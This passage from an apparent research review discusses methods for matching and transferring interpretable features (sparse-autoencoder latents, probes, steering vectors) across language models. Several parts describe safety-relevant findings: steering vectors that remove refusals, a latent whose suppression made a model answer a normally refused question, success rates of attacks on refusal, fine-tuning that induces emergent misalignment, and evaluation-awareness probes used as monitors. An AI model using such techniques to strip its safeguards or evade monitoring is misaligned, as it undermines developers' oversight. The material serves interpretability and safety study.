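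Requiring a minimum number of activations makes high correlations by chance much rarer. Ognev and colleagues matched only latents that were active at least 10 times in 100,000 positions. If 32,768 latents were each active on exactly 10 random positions, a latent's best chance match would nearly always have a correlation of about 0.1, and about 1 latent in 75 would have a match of 0.2. Different latents can correlate more strongly in real text, because related tokens come in clusters. If only one document in the sample is about bombs, then latents for bombs, chemistry and police reports may all be active in it and correlate strongly.

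A suitable null distribution breaks the link between the two models' texts and then repeats the whole search:

1. Cut the texts into passages of equal length and assign model B's activations to the wrong passages. Use the same shuffle for all of B's latents, so that they stay correlated with one another as before.
2. Search for the best match to A's latent again, with the same candidates and filters, and record its correlation.
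3. Repeat this for R different shuffles. If b of them produce a best match at least as strong as the real one, then p = (b + 1)/(R + 1).

If 4 of 999 shuffles reach the real value, p is 0.005. This p-value is valid if the researcher chose the latent beforehand. If she tried 50 deception latents in model A and reported the one with the best match, each shuffle has to include all 50 and record the highest correlation among them. Rare latents often produce high correlations by chance and would usually set that maximum, so she should first convert each correlation into a p-value for its own latent and then record the lowest p-value instead.

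Lan and colleagues build their null distribution by pairing the same latents at random, without repeating the search for matches. This is a reasonable test of whether matched latents have similar relations, but it can't show that any individual match is better than a search would find by chance. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) tests whether two models' sparse features are independent using the highest correlation over all possible orderings of the latents. Taking the maximum would give a positive value even if the features were independent, so each shuffled dataset needs the same maximisation.

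This test only rules out that the two latents are unrelated. A latent for bomb requests and a latent for news about explosions would pass it. A stricter version shuffles texts only within categories, such as harmful requests or news reports. If the real correlation is no higher than those from this shuffle, the latents' activations correspond by category but not by individual text. To estimate the strength of a match without inflation from the search, the researcher can choose the pair on half of the texts and measure its correlation on the other half.

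### Training one dictionary for several models

Matching can fail even when the models share a feature, because each dictionary contains latents that would not reappear if the SAE were retrained. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for two models. It has an encoder and a decoder for each model. As Jiralerspong and Bricken describe it, the crosscoder averages the two encoders' scores for each latent, keeps only the highest scores, and uses the resulting activations to reconstruct both models' activations. Latent i therefore has one activation but two directions, d_A in model A and d_B in model B. Researchers judge whether it belongs to one model by the relative length of these directions:

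R = ‖d_A‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

A value near 0.5 suggests a shared latent, and a value near 1 suggests a latent that only A uses.

A universal SAE also has separate encoders and decoders for each model, but during training it encodes only one model's activations, chosen at random for each batch of text, rather than averaging across models. It trains the decoders to reconstruct every model's activations from that encoding. The dictionary therefore works when only one model is running, whereas a standard crosscoder does not work well in that case.

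Ognev and colleagues' SharedSAE combines both ideas. They trained it on Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma base models with 4 million aligned positions, using 32,768 latents of which 128 are active at a time. Each model m has its own encoder, which produces a list of non-negative scores a_m. In half of the training steps, all the models choose the active latents together:

I = TopK(Σ a_m / ‖a_m‖)

In the other half, one randomly chosen model u makes the selection for all of them, I = TopK(a_u).

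Dividing by ‖a_m‖ prevents the model with the largest scores from determining the selection alone. Suppose that model A's scores for three latents are (3, 4, 0), model B's are (4000, 0, 3000), and two latents are to be active. The plain sum is (4003, 4, 3000), which selects the first and third latents, the same two that B's scores alone would select. After division by the lengths, 5 and 5000, the scores are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6). Their sum is (1.4, 0.8, 0.6), which selects the first and second. The typical activation lengths of these four models differ by three orders of magnitude, and without the division, Gemma had 93% of the influence on the selection.

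Each model then keeps its own scores for the selected latents, and its decoder reconstructs its activation from them. The decoder also has to reconstruct that activation from every other model's scores, after rescaling them to the right size. With N models, the loss is

L = (1/N) Σ E(x_m, x̂_m) + (λ / N(N − 1)) Σ E(x_n, x̂_m→n) + L_aux/32

where E(x, x̂) = ‖x − x̂‖²/‖x‖² is the relative squared error. The first sum covers each model's reconstruction from its own scores. The second covers all ordered pairs of different models, with x̂_m→n being the reconstruction of model n's activation from model m's scores, and λ is normally 1. L_aux is an auxiliary term that keeps latents from falling permanently inactive.

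When each model selected latents alone, SharedSAE explained 80.3% of the variance in its activations on average, compared with 83.1% for SAEs trained on each model separately. To add a model later, Ognev and colleagues freeze the dictionary and train only an encoder and decoder for it, so existing descriptions still apply. An instruction-tuned Llama added this way did as well as with its own SAE. But good reconstruction of activations on educational web text doesn't show that the dictionary has a latent for refusal.

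### Three tests of whether latents are shared

A shared dictionary does not guarantee that the models use it the same way. For example, latent 500 could respond to bombs in Qwen and to cooking in Gemma. Ognev and colleagues tested for this in three ways, mostly with latents selected separately for each model.

They first checked whether the models choose the same latents. For the same token, all four models had about 59 of their 128 active latents in common, compared with about 3 by chance. In a typical pair of models, 31.5 of a latent's 50 strongest positions coincided. For latents from separate SAEs that they matched afterwards, 13.5 did.

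Next they correlated the latents' activations between models. The median correlation was 0.785, compared with 0.43 for separate SAEs. This comparison is, if anything, generous to the separate SAEs, because each of their latents was matched with its best partner in the entire other dictionary.

The third test was whether one description fits a latent in every model. For 90 latents, Ognev and colleagues wrote a description from each model's strongest examples without seeing the others, and for 88 of them all four descriptions named the same concept. However, they had chosen these latents partly for their high correlations between models. In a broader sample of 100 latents, few descriptions were clear enough to use. About 17% of the latents scored at least 0.9 for clarity in at least one model, and those latents averaged 0.85 across all four. Separate SAEs also produced few clear descriptions,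 so the shortage seems to come from SAEs or the labelling method rather than from sharing the dictionary.

Agreement about what the latents do was weaker. Ognev and colleagues gave each labelled latent an input score, for how well it captures a pattern in the text, and an output score, for how clearly amplifying it affects what the model writes. The average correlation between models was 0.52 for input scores and 0.48 for output scores, so a latent's output score in one model accounts for a little under a quarter of the variation in another. Measurement noise could explain some of the shortfall, and the paper doesn't report how reliable the scores are. Even a high correlation would not have shown that the effects are the same, because a latent could have a clear but different effect in each model.

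Ognev and colleagues measured the effects more directly by adding each latent's direction to the model's activations and listing the 30 tokens whose probability score rose most. For a typical latent, two models' lists overlapped by 0.19, while mismatched latents had no overlap. This understates the agreement when models express a concept in different words. For example, a latent for geological layers promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and Chinese equivalents in Qwen. Steering with 12 latents also showed partial agreement. At moderate steering strength, the share of outputs containing the intended concept rose by 0.30 to 0.42, depending on the model, while random latents changed it by at most 0.04. Latents for broad topics often worked in several models, but latents for specific tokens such as month names never did. The researchers conclude that functional agreement is partial, so a safety team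 could reuse a latent's description but would still have to test its effect in each model.

### Agreement that training creates

The same experiments show that a joint dictionary can overstate how well features match across models. SPARC, an earlier shared dictionary, always selects active latents using all the models' scores together. Its median correlation between models was 0.937, higher than SharedSAE's 0.901 under joint selection. Selecting latents separately for each model lowered SPARC's median to 0.000 but SharedSAE's only to 0.785. Joint selection activates a latent on the same tokens in every model, which alone makes the activations correlate.

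SPARC's median correlation of zero depends on which latents were compared. When each model selected its latents on its own, Gemma used 7,719 and OLMo used 31,097. Pairs of models that included Gemma agreed well, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.77, because the comparison covered only a heavily used core. The other pairs included thousands of rarely active latents with no agreement, and these dominated the median. Because a single median can hide a core of well-shared latents, a researcher interested in one latent should look up that latent's own correlation.

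Selecting latents from each model's scores alone removes the effect of joint selection during the test, but training still pushes the models' scores to agree. SharedSAE's loss rewards each model's scores for reconstructing the other models' activations. In an earlier, smaller run, removing this reward lowered the median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70. In effect, the reward trains model B's encoder to detect whatever helps reconstruct model A's activations. If B's activations contain that information, the encoder can learn to detect it, even if a dictionary trained on B alone would have no latent for it. A shared latent is therefore good evidence that both models represent a property in readable form, but weaker evidence that the property is a natural unit in both.

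Ognev and colleagues also shuffled the latents' pairing between models 100 times, within groups of latents with similar frequencies, and the correlation fell to about zero. By one count, the average latent served 3.88 of the four models, but shuffled latents scored 3.65, so that count is a weak measure of sharing. When they tested the dictionary on Wikipedia, which was not used to train it, the median correlation was 0.72. Finally, they compared the arrangement of the decoder directions, which doesn't depend on which latents are active. The SVCCA score was 0.34, against 0.17 for shuffled pairs. All these results support real sharing, though the last one does so only modestly.

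Small samples can create apparent differences too. Of the 1,397 latents that seemed to belong to a single model on 20,000 tokens, only 305 still did on 100,000. Another 497 turned out to be shared, and almost all the rest were active too rarely to classify. When Ognev and colleagues examined the 66 least correlated single-model latents without any selection step, 41 responded in other models. Only 24 latents in the whole dictionary responded in just one model, and 21 of those were in Gemma.

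### Latents dedicated to one model

A standard crosscoder has the opposite weakness of favouring shared latents, which is a problem when the aim is to find differences. A latent that helps to reconstruct both models' activations reduces the loss more than one that helps with only one model's, so training learns exclusive latents late. Jiralerspong and Bricken divide the dictionary in advance, so that some latents can reconstruct only model A's activations, some only model B's, and the rest both. Since an exclusive latent's direction in the other model is fixed at zero, training puts no pressure on it to become shared.

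Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the divided crosscoder on synthetic activations built from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two models. It found more of the exclusive concepts than the standard crosscoder, particularly when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It also usually produced more false positives, some of which were shared concepts that it had placed in an exclusive part of the dictionary. The design contributes to these errors because the exclusive latents have to represent something whether or not the models differ. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

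Nobody knows which features are exclusive to one of two real models, so they scored exclusivity with a separate test. They fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to carry a latent's direction across, and steered each model with its version of the direction. Claude Opus 4.1 rated the similarity of the resulting texts from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. When they compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, more of the dedicated latents got the maximum score than of the standard crosscoder's most one-sided latents. The two designs' shared latents scored almost identically.

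The method found several differences that matter for behaviour:

- A latent in Qwen controls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Weakening it made the model answer a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refuses, and a similar latent appeared in a DeepSeek model.
- A latent in Llama produces claims of American superiority.
- A latent in GPT-OSS-20B controls refusals on copyright grounds, which Jiralerspong and Bricken had not expected. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

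These were the clearest cases, and most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Whether a latent was found also depended on the random seed. The Communist Party latent appeared in all three runs with the same settings, but the American one appeared in only two. The absence of a latent from one run is therefore poor evidence that the models don't differ.

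A maximum exclusivity score doesn't show that the other model lacks the concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Qwen has a direction with no direct linear counterpart in Llama. Even this narrower claim depends on the quality of the map between the models. Alpman and Altun found that maps with a good overall fit can shrink directions in which the anchor texts vary little, and a politically sensitive direction may be one of them. A further check would be to label texts by whether Qwen's latent is active, then train a new probe on Llama's activations for the same texts. If the probe works well on new texts, Llama represents the property, and the models differ in the direction that represents it or in how they use it.

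### Matching by description

The easiest way to match latents is to compare their written descriptions. This requires no aligned tokens, and descriptions often already exist for published dictionaries. But when Lan and colleagues paired latents by meaning instead of activation, the results were good for some examples and poor for others.

Activation-to-text systems offer a newer way to compare features across models. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, released in May 2026, include a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, and it can also describe the direction of an SAE latent. A researcher can use a linear map to carry a latent's direction from model A into model B, then compare the description from B's system with the one from A's. In a trial with 45 latents carried from a Qwen model to a Gemma model, the two descriptions of the same latent were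 usually more alike than descriptions of different latents. However, Gemma's system described a latent for food preparation as one for preparing mushrooms, and a researcher without the original description would have accepted this narrower one.

A correct description can also leave out how much of a concept a latent covers. One of Peng and colleagues' pairs is labeled "trigonometric half-angle identities" in both Gemini and Nemotron, and both latents respond strongly to questions about half-angle formulas. But Gemini's latent also responds to several double-angle problems that don't activate Nemotron's at all, and their correlation is only 0.58. In another pair, both latents respond to sign languages, but Nemotron's also responds weakly to texts about the World Trade Organization. Anyone comparing only the labels, or only the strongest examples, would call the latents in each pair identical.

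Ognev and colleagues used a stricter test when searching for latents that represent particular concepts. They wrote eight matched pairs of texts for each of 13 concepts and kept a latent only if it separated the pairs in the right direction in all four models. They then checked which other texts activated it most strongly and rejected it if it was responding to a related topic instead of the concept. Most candidates failed. For deception, a researcher could write separate groups of texts for outright lies, misleading omissions, lies told in role-play and honest reports about fraud, then compare how the two latents respond to each group.

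## Testing whether matched features have the same effects

Two latents can respond to the same texts in two models and still have different effects. For instance, the times when SharedSAE's latents were active matched well across models, but their effects on what each model wrote matched only partly. A team that wants to suppress a feature in model B because suppressing it worked in model A therefore has to intervene in both models and compare the results.

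### Setting up a fair comparison

Suppose a researcher maps a refusal direction from model A into model B, adds it to B's activations, and finds that B refuses 24 percentage points more requests. This increase is hard to interpret by itself, because adding any direction strongly enough changes what a model writes. She also needs to know how much else the mapped direction changed and what adding other directions would have done.

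Using the same steering strength in every model is not enough. Sadeghi and Becker scaled each push to the length of the activation, but a push of a tenth of that length still had about 100 times the side effect in Gemma that it had in Llama and Qwen. They therefore compared directions at a fixed side effect, measured on 200 neutral sentences:

K = average of KL(p₀ ‖ p₁)

Here p₀ and p₁ are the model's probabilities for the next token without and with steering. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far apart they are and is 0 if they are identical. Sadeghi and Becker steered at six strengths and interpolated between the results to estimate the effect at the chosen K. They interpolated along √K because K grows with the square of the strength when the strength is small. If one strength gives K = 0.0004 and an effect of 0.10, and the next gives K = 0.0036 and an effect of 0.40, then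 the effect at K = 0.0016 is about 0.25, because its square root, 0.04, is halfway between 0.02 and 0.06.

Reporting results only at the best steering strength can mislead. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) summarises an experiment by Agarwal, who moved concept directions between five models. At the best strength for each pair of models, the transferred direction had a win rate of 71.0%, compared with 68.0% for the target model's own direction and 65.7% for the baseline. The model's own direction added only 2.3 points over the baseline, so there was hardly any effect to transfer, although the first two win rates alone would look like perfect transfer.

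Pushing a model along random directions of the same size shows how much any push of that size would change its behaviour. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction shifted the behaviour under study by 6.6 and 7.8 points at two high strengths. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that random pushes made some larger Qwen models drift towards English. Using several random directions is better, since a single one may be unusually harmless or disruptive.

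A shuffled map is a stricter control. The researcher refits the map on mismatched pairs of anchor texts, then applies it to A's direction. The resulting direction still lies where B's activations vary most, as the real transferred direction probably does, but it no longer depends on any correspondence between the models.

B's own direction shows how large an effect to expect. It isn't a strict ceiling, because a transferred direction occasionally works better. If B's own direction raises refusals by 40 points and a random one by 6, the transferred direction's 24 points are 60% of the native effect, but only

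(24 − 6) / (40 − 6) = 53%

of what the native direction adds to a random push. The ratio is meaningless when B's own direction barely works, because it then divides by a number close to zero. The source has to work too. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) transferred probes between 17 languages within a model, and for four of the languages the original probe was no better than chance.

A small K doesn't guarantee that B still works normally, because K covers only the next token after neutral sentences. A model can predict those tokens well but write nonsense when it answers a harmful request. The researcher should also check whether B's answers are coherent and whether its performance on unrelated tasks has changed.

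### Reading and steering in three models

A November 2026 study by Sadeghi and Becker applied much of this design to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. For truthfulness, they measured how much steering raised the likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one on 817 questions. For sentiment, they measured how much steering shifted the models' continuations of 2,000 Yelp reviews from negative to positive words.

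Within each model, they compared linear discriminants with different values of a constant, λ. A larger λ brings the discriminant closer to the plain mean difference. In all six combinations of model and property, the best probe had a λ of about one to three times the average within-class variance per coordinate. The best steering direction had a λ 10 to 316 times that variance, so it was much nearer the mean difference. When they repeated the test at ten depths, the best steering direction was nearer the mean difference than the best probe was in 59 of 60 cases.

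The angle between the probe and the mean difference explains much of the gap between their effects. If the model responds only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference, most of a push along a probe at a wide angle to it has no effect. For truthfulness, the best probe should then have about a third of the mean difference's effect. It had 21% in Llama, 25% in Qwen and 64% in Gemma.

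When the sentiment probes used long reviews but the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words, the best probe seemed to steer about as well as the mean difference, and directions between the two did 27–56% better. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, a direction near the best probe had only 22–54% of the mean difference's effect. The advantage of the intermediate directions disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. If a comparison between models mixes texts in this way, a difference in prompts could easily look like a difference in features.

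They then transferred the best probes and the mean differences from one model to another. For each transferred direction, the table gives the above-chance probing performance or the steering effect as a share of the target model's own.

| From → to | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
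| Llama → Gemma | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Qwen → Llama | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Qwen → Gemma | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma → Llama | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Steering transferred less well than probing in every case except sentiment from Llama to Qwen. By the thresholds fixed in advance (at least 0.8 for strong sharing, below 0.5 for weak), both probing and steering transferred strongly in the two sentiment comparisons into Qwen. For truthfulness from Llama to Gemma, probing transferred strongly but steering transferred weakly. The other nine comparisons were inconclusive because their steering scores were between 0.53 and 0.72.

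The count of 11 out of 12 also overstates the evidence. Each model takes part in eight of the comparisons, so one unusual model could produce much of the pattern. AUROC also compresses differences near its maximum. If a probe with an AUROC of 0.97 loses a third of the separation between the two classes, its AUROC falls only to about 0.895, which is still 84% of its original performance above chance. When Sadeghi and Becker rescored the probes by separation, the probes kept 65–79% of it, and steering transferred less well than the probes in nine comparisons instead of 11, including all six on truthfulness.

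Some of the steering loss may come from the maps, which were fitted on neutral text. They explained 48–70% of the variance in new neutral text but only 13–47% in the truthfulness and sentiment texts. Sadeghi and Becker had decided to call a feature unshared only if the map fitted both kinds of text almost equally well, and no map did. The experiment therefore could not have shown that two models lack a common feature, however badly the directions transferred.

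Using the wrong transfer rule can also make a shared feature look absent. Probes transferred into Gemma with the steering rule achieved between −10% and 17% of the performance of Gemma's own probe, while probes transferred with the correct rule achieved 86–91%.

A third property, "unknown", shows why the comparison with a random direction matters. Steering towards "unknown" makes a model answer "I don't know" more often. Sadeghi and Becker counted how often this happened on questions that the model had got wrong and answered inconsistently when asked again. Transferred directions achieved 30–79% of the native effect, but a random direction also raised the rate. In Qwen, a random direction raised it by 9 points, Llama's direction by 12 and Qwen's own by 30. Subtracting the random direction's effect from the other two reduces Llama's share of the native effect from 40% to about 14%. Across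 the six pairs, the corrected shares are 14–71%. Probes for "unknown" kept 89–96%.

### What a claim based on probes leaves open

A successful probe transfer shows that model B's activations contain the information and that the map can locate it, but not that B's later layers use the information along the direction the probe reads. If an evaluation-awareness probe transfers from an older model to a newer one, a team has good reason to try it as a monitor. But the team needs a separate steering test before concluding that subtracting the same direction will stop evaluation awareness from affecting the newer model's behavior.

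A direction that works poorly as a probe can still be useful for steering, so a poor probe result alone doesn't justify discarding it. Gemma's mean-difference direction for truthfulness had an AUROC of only 0.596, yet it steered Gemma and, when transferred to the other two models, had 62–69% of the native effect.

The cosine between two directions doesn't settle whether they have the same effect either. The sentiment directions transferred into Gemma from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, but achieved 72% and 70% of its effect. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that most of Gemma's mean difference lies along directions that carry no sentiment. If so, two vectors can differ along those directions and still shift sentiment the same way.

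### Steering vectors carried between other models

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* that an affine map (a matrix plus an offset) relates the activations of models trained on the same data with the same tokenizer. They fitted such maps between two models from the same family, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, on about ten million tokens and used them to transfer steering vectors. A transferred vector for removing refusals worked about as well as the target model's own vector over a range of strengths.

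The test used only 15 responses per strength. In their main steering experiments, Bello and colleagues compared the transferred vector with the native vector and with no steering, but not with a random direction. They also report a high correlation between the large model's answers to multiple-choice questions under the two vectors. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the same model is answering the same questions, so at a strength of zero the correlation would be 1 whatever the vectors were. Correlating the changes from the unsteered answers would avoid this problem. By their description, they also added the map's offset to each steering vector, although the offset should cancel.

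Transfer can fail even within this family. When Chen and colleagues steered the 2B model on a language task involving Bulgarian, they succeeded 31% of the time with its own vector and 1% of the time with the 9B model's vector. For Czech, the rates were 42% and 2%. Vectors for languages that are common in web text transferred better, so safety features that are rare in the texts used to fit a map may transfer poorly. Transfer also depends on the mapping method. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026), success rates for attacks on refusal ranged from 0.3% to 84% across methods for a single pair of models.

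Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, used stronger controls on a simpler kind of feature. For each word, they calculated the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, now or later in the text. The Jacobian of the title is the table of derivatives that says how a small change at that layer alters the final layer. Averaged over many texts, it gives

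v = Jᵀu

where u is the vector that the model uses to score the word at the output. They fitted one rotation between two models on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others that shared no stem with them, for 56 ordered pairs of models from different families.

They then steered the second model with each rotated vector and measured how the probabilities of about 2,500 other words changed. Steering towards "dog", for example, should raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". In the middle layers, these changes correlated at 0.78 with those produced by the second model's own vector, and in late layers at 0.72. The best unrestricted linear map reached 0.85 and 0.78. Shuffled maps gave correlations of zero or less, so the result depends on the correspondence between the models. But a map between the output vectors alone, ignoring the layers in between, reached 0.68. Much of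 the agreement at these depths could therefore come from similar output vocabularies.

A vector transferred from model A to model B can score well without having the same effect in both models, because the score compares it with B's own vector in B, not with A's vector in A. When Murphy and Brostow compared the side effects that each model's own vector for a word had in that model, the correlation was only 0.44–0.45. A safety team that wants to apply a conclusion about one model to the other should therefore also compare the models' outcomes on the same prompts.

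Tests on vision models show why it is useful to have both a lower and an upper reference. Vectors rotated from language models into image classifiers that had never seen text raised the log-odds of the intended class by 3.10. A shuffled map raised it by only 0.06, so the correspondence is real. The classifiers' own vectors raised it by 13.5, so the transferred vectors had only 23% of the native effect. About two-thirds of the rise from the transferred vectors was shared with closely related classes. These results concern single words, and a deception feature may not correspond to any word.

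### The same effect from different mechanisms

Two models can share a direction and its effect but compute the feature differently. Suppose model A activates its harmfulness feature when a request contains words like "bomb", and model B activates its own when the request has a harmful purpose. In both models, a later layer turns the feature into a refusal. On a test set where every harmful request contains an obvious keyword, probes transfer perfectly. Steering transfers too, because adding the direction bypasses the step that differs. A harmful request in innocent words would reveal the difference, because it would activate the feature only in B.

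To find such differences, researchers have to intervene on the components that produce the feature. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, did this for emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misaligned on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports recommendations.

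In each model, they extracted a misalignment direction from 50 pairs of good and bad answers. They then copied the outputs of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, one at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original. They ranked 368 heads by how far each copy moved the activation towards the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. Three random sets of five would share about 0.001 heads on average, but this baseline is too easy to beat, because some heads probably have a large influence after any fine-tuning.

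The intervention on behaviour is better evidence. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model, and did the same for ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | After replacing top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
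| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers did not become less coherent, and scores on 30 simple maths questions changed by at most one question. But these rates come from only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each. More than half of the medical model's misalignment remained, so the five heads are only part of the mechanism in that model.

Finally, they transplanted the outputs of the three common heads from one fine-tuned model into another. This restored 59% to 119% of the effect that the receiving model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers, so the heads are partly interchangeable. As Haseeb and Tahir acknowledge, this doesn't show that the models perform identical computations, since a transplanted output also includes whatever earlier layers contributed to it.

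### Fine-tunes of one checkpoint are not independent evidence

The three models in that study inherited the same heads from the same checkpoint. Fine-tuning may simply have adjusted machinery that was already there.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives evidence for this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any misaligned fine-tuning, Nadaf ran the model on identical answers under two prompts, one describing the writer as reckless and the other as careful, and used the differences in activations to define a small subspace at each of several layers. Removing these subspaces throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random subspaces of the same dimension left the rate at 27.5%. Adding a vector from the subspace to the original model's activations made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while adding a random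 vector of the same length had no effect.

The controls are good but incomplete. A random subspace holds very little of a typical activation, so removing it disturbs the model less than removing one that the model uses heavily. Nadaf did not run a control that removed an equally large share of the activation. The intervention also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, so it may have removed the ability to play a bad character in general. Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning reduced misalignment by just 36%.

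Three published fine-tunes of this checkpoint shifted its activations in nearly the same direction. Their similarity was 0.90 on Nadaf's index, compared with 0.11 for random changes to the weights. Because the fine-tunes differ only in their training data, their agreement shows that different bad examples change one model in a similar way. It provides little evidence about whether a Llama or Gemma model would develop the same feature.

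Removing the same direction can have different effects even in models fine-tuned from the same parent. Soligo and colleagues had reported cosines mostly above 0.8 between misalignment directions from different fine-tunes. But *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found a counterexample in two fine-tunes of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, one trained on bad medical advice and the other on insecure code. Removing the medical model's misalignment direction made that model less misaligned, but removing the same direction from the code model made the code model more misaligned.

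A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much ancestry can reduce the evidence. If the results from n fine-tunes of one checkpoint have a correlation of r with each other, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent results. With r = 0.8, twelve fine-tunes of one checkpoint are worth about 1.2. Three fine-tunes from each of four unrelated checkpoints are worth about 4.6, although this is generous, because developers train unrelated models on much of the same web text. For a company that only wants to know whether a feature survives its own updates to one checkpoint, the twelve related models are the right sample.

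## How brain cell censuses settle conflicting classifications

Two features can pass one test of sameness and fail another, for instance when a probe transfers well between models but a steering direction does not. Neuroscientists have dealt with a similar problem for much longer. They want to list the types of neuron in the brain, but they can sort neurons by gene expression (which genes are active in a cell), shape, firing pattern or wiring to other cells. Each kind of measurement, or modality, can produce a different list.

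How much the lists differ depends on the tissue. *Common cell type nomenclature for the mammalian brain* (Miller, Gouwens and colleagues, 2020) contrasts the retina with the cortex. In the retina, neurons with the same shape also have consistent connections, spacing and gene expression, so the lists often correspond one-to-one. In the cortex, a type defined by shape and firing sometimes contains several gene-expression types, and some gene-expression types contain neurons of several shapes. Large projects called cell censuses have had to decide how to handle these mismatches, and researchers comparing features across AI models can borrow some of their methods.

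### Several measurements from one neuron

If one laboratory sorts neurons by shape and another sorts different neurons by gene expression, nobody can tell which shapes go with which genes. Patch-seq avoids this by measuring firing, gene expression and shape in the same cell. A researcher seals the tip of a glass pipette onto a neuron in a fresh slice of brain, injects pulses of current and records how the neuron fires. As she records, a tracer called biocytin spreads from the pipette into the neuron's branches. She then sucks out part of the cell's contents and sequences the RNA to see which genes were active. Finally, she stains the slice to make the biocytin visible and traces the neuron's shape.

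Scala, Kobak and colleagues (2020), in *Phenotypic variation of transcriptomic cell types in mouse motor cortex*, sampled more than 2,000 neurons from adult mice. They analysed the 1,227 that passed their quality checks and reconstructed the shape of about half of those. A parallel study had already divided the neurons of the motor cortex into 90 types by gene expression. Scala and colleagues assigned each of their neurons to the type whose average expression it resembled most, and their sample covered 77 of the 90 types.

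The types belong to broader families, many of them named after a characteristic gene, such as Pvalb, Sst and Vip. The families differed in firing and shape as well as in gene expression. A classifier that assigned each neuron to a family based on the ten neurons with the most similar firing was mostly right. The main exception was a pair of excitatory families, IT and ET neurons, whose firing overlapped strongly. IT neurons project to other parts of the cortex and the striatum, while ET neurons project further, for example to the brainstem. Firing and shape together separated the families better than either did alone.

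Within a family, the types graded into one another. Scala and colleagues measured how much 200 pairs of types from the same family differed in gene expression and in firing, and the two distances had a correlation of 0.60. Discrete types could also produce such a correlation if some were more closely related than others, so differences within single types are better evidence for gradation. In one Vip type, some neurons rebounded strongly after an inhibiting current ended and others hardly did. Those that rebounded weakly had gene expression close to that of a neighbouring type that also rebounds weakly.

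A few types seemed to be in the wrong family. One type belonged to the Sst family by gene expression, but many of its neurons fired like Pvalb neurons. Its gene expression also lay between the two families, so the two measurements conflicted less than they seemed to. Scala and colleagues compare the overall picture to a banana tree, which has a few large leaves, rather than an olive tree, which has many small ones. They acknowledge that some of the variation may be technical. They recorded most neurons at room temperature to keep them alive longer, but follow-up recordings at body temperature confirmed the gradation in Sst neurons.

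So modalities may disagree about a fine boundary because no sharp boundary exists. In that case, choosing the "right" modality would not help, but a claim about the family would still be sound.

### Gene expression as the anchor

The census of the motor cortex had to fit together many more kinds of data. Callaway, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *A multimodal cell census and atlas of the mammalian primary motor cortex*, combined eleven companion studies of mice, marmosets and humans, including the one by Scala and colleagues. They described everything in relation to one classification, the mouse cell types defined by gene expression. They chose it largely for practical reasons. It came from the largest datasets, had the finest resolution, and had already served as the reference for nearly all the comparisons between modalities and species. They also argue that gene expression reflects the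 genetic programs through which cell types develop and evolve.

To attach another modality to the anchor, researchers need to measure it together with a molecular property of the same cell. Patch-seq does this for firing and shape. For position, the census used MERFISH, which images the RNA of about 250 genes in intact slices of tissue. For long-range wiring, researchers injected a tracer into a target region, let it travel back along the axons to the motor cortex, and then examined the gene expression or DNA of the labelled cells. The molecular measurement places each cell in the anchor classification, much as anchor texts link the activations of two models.

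The different kinds of measurement and the different species agreed closely on about 25 subclasses (roughly the families above, plus non-neuronal cells). At finer levels, the number of types fell as more kinds of measurement or more species were combined. Gene expression in mice gave 116 clusters, 90 of them neuronal. Adding data on chemical marks on the DNA and on which stretches of DNA were accessible reduced the 90 neuronal clusters to 56. Combining gene expression from all three species left 45 types, 37 of them neuronal.

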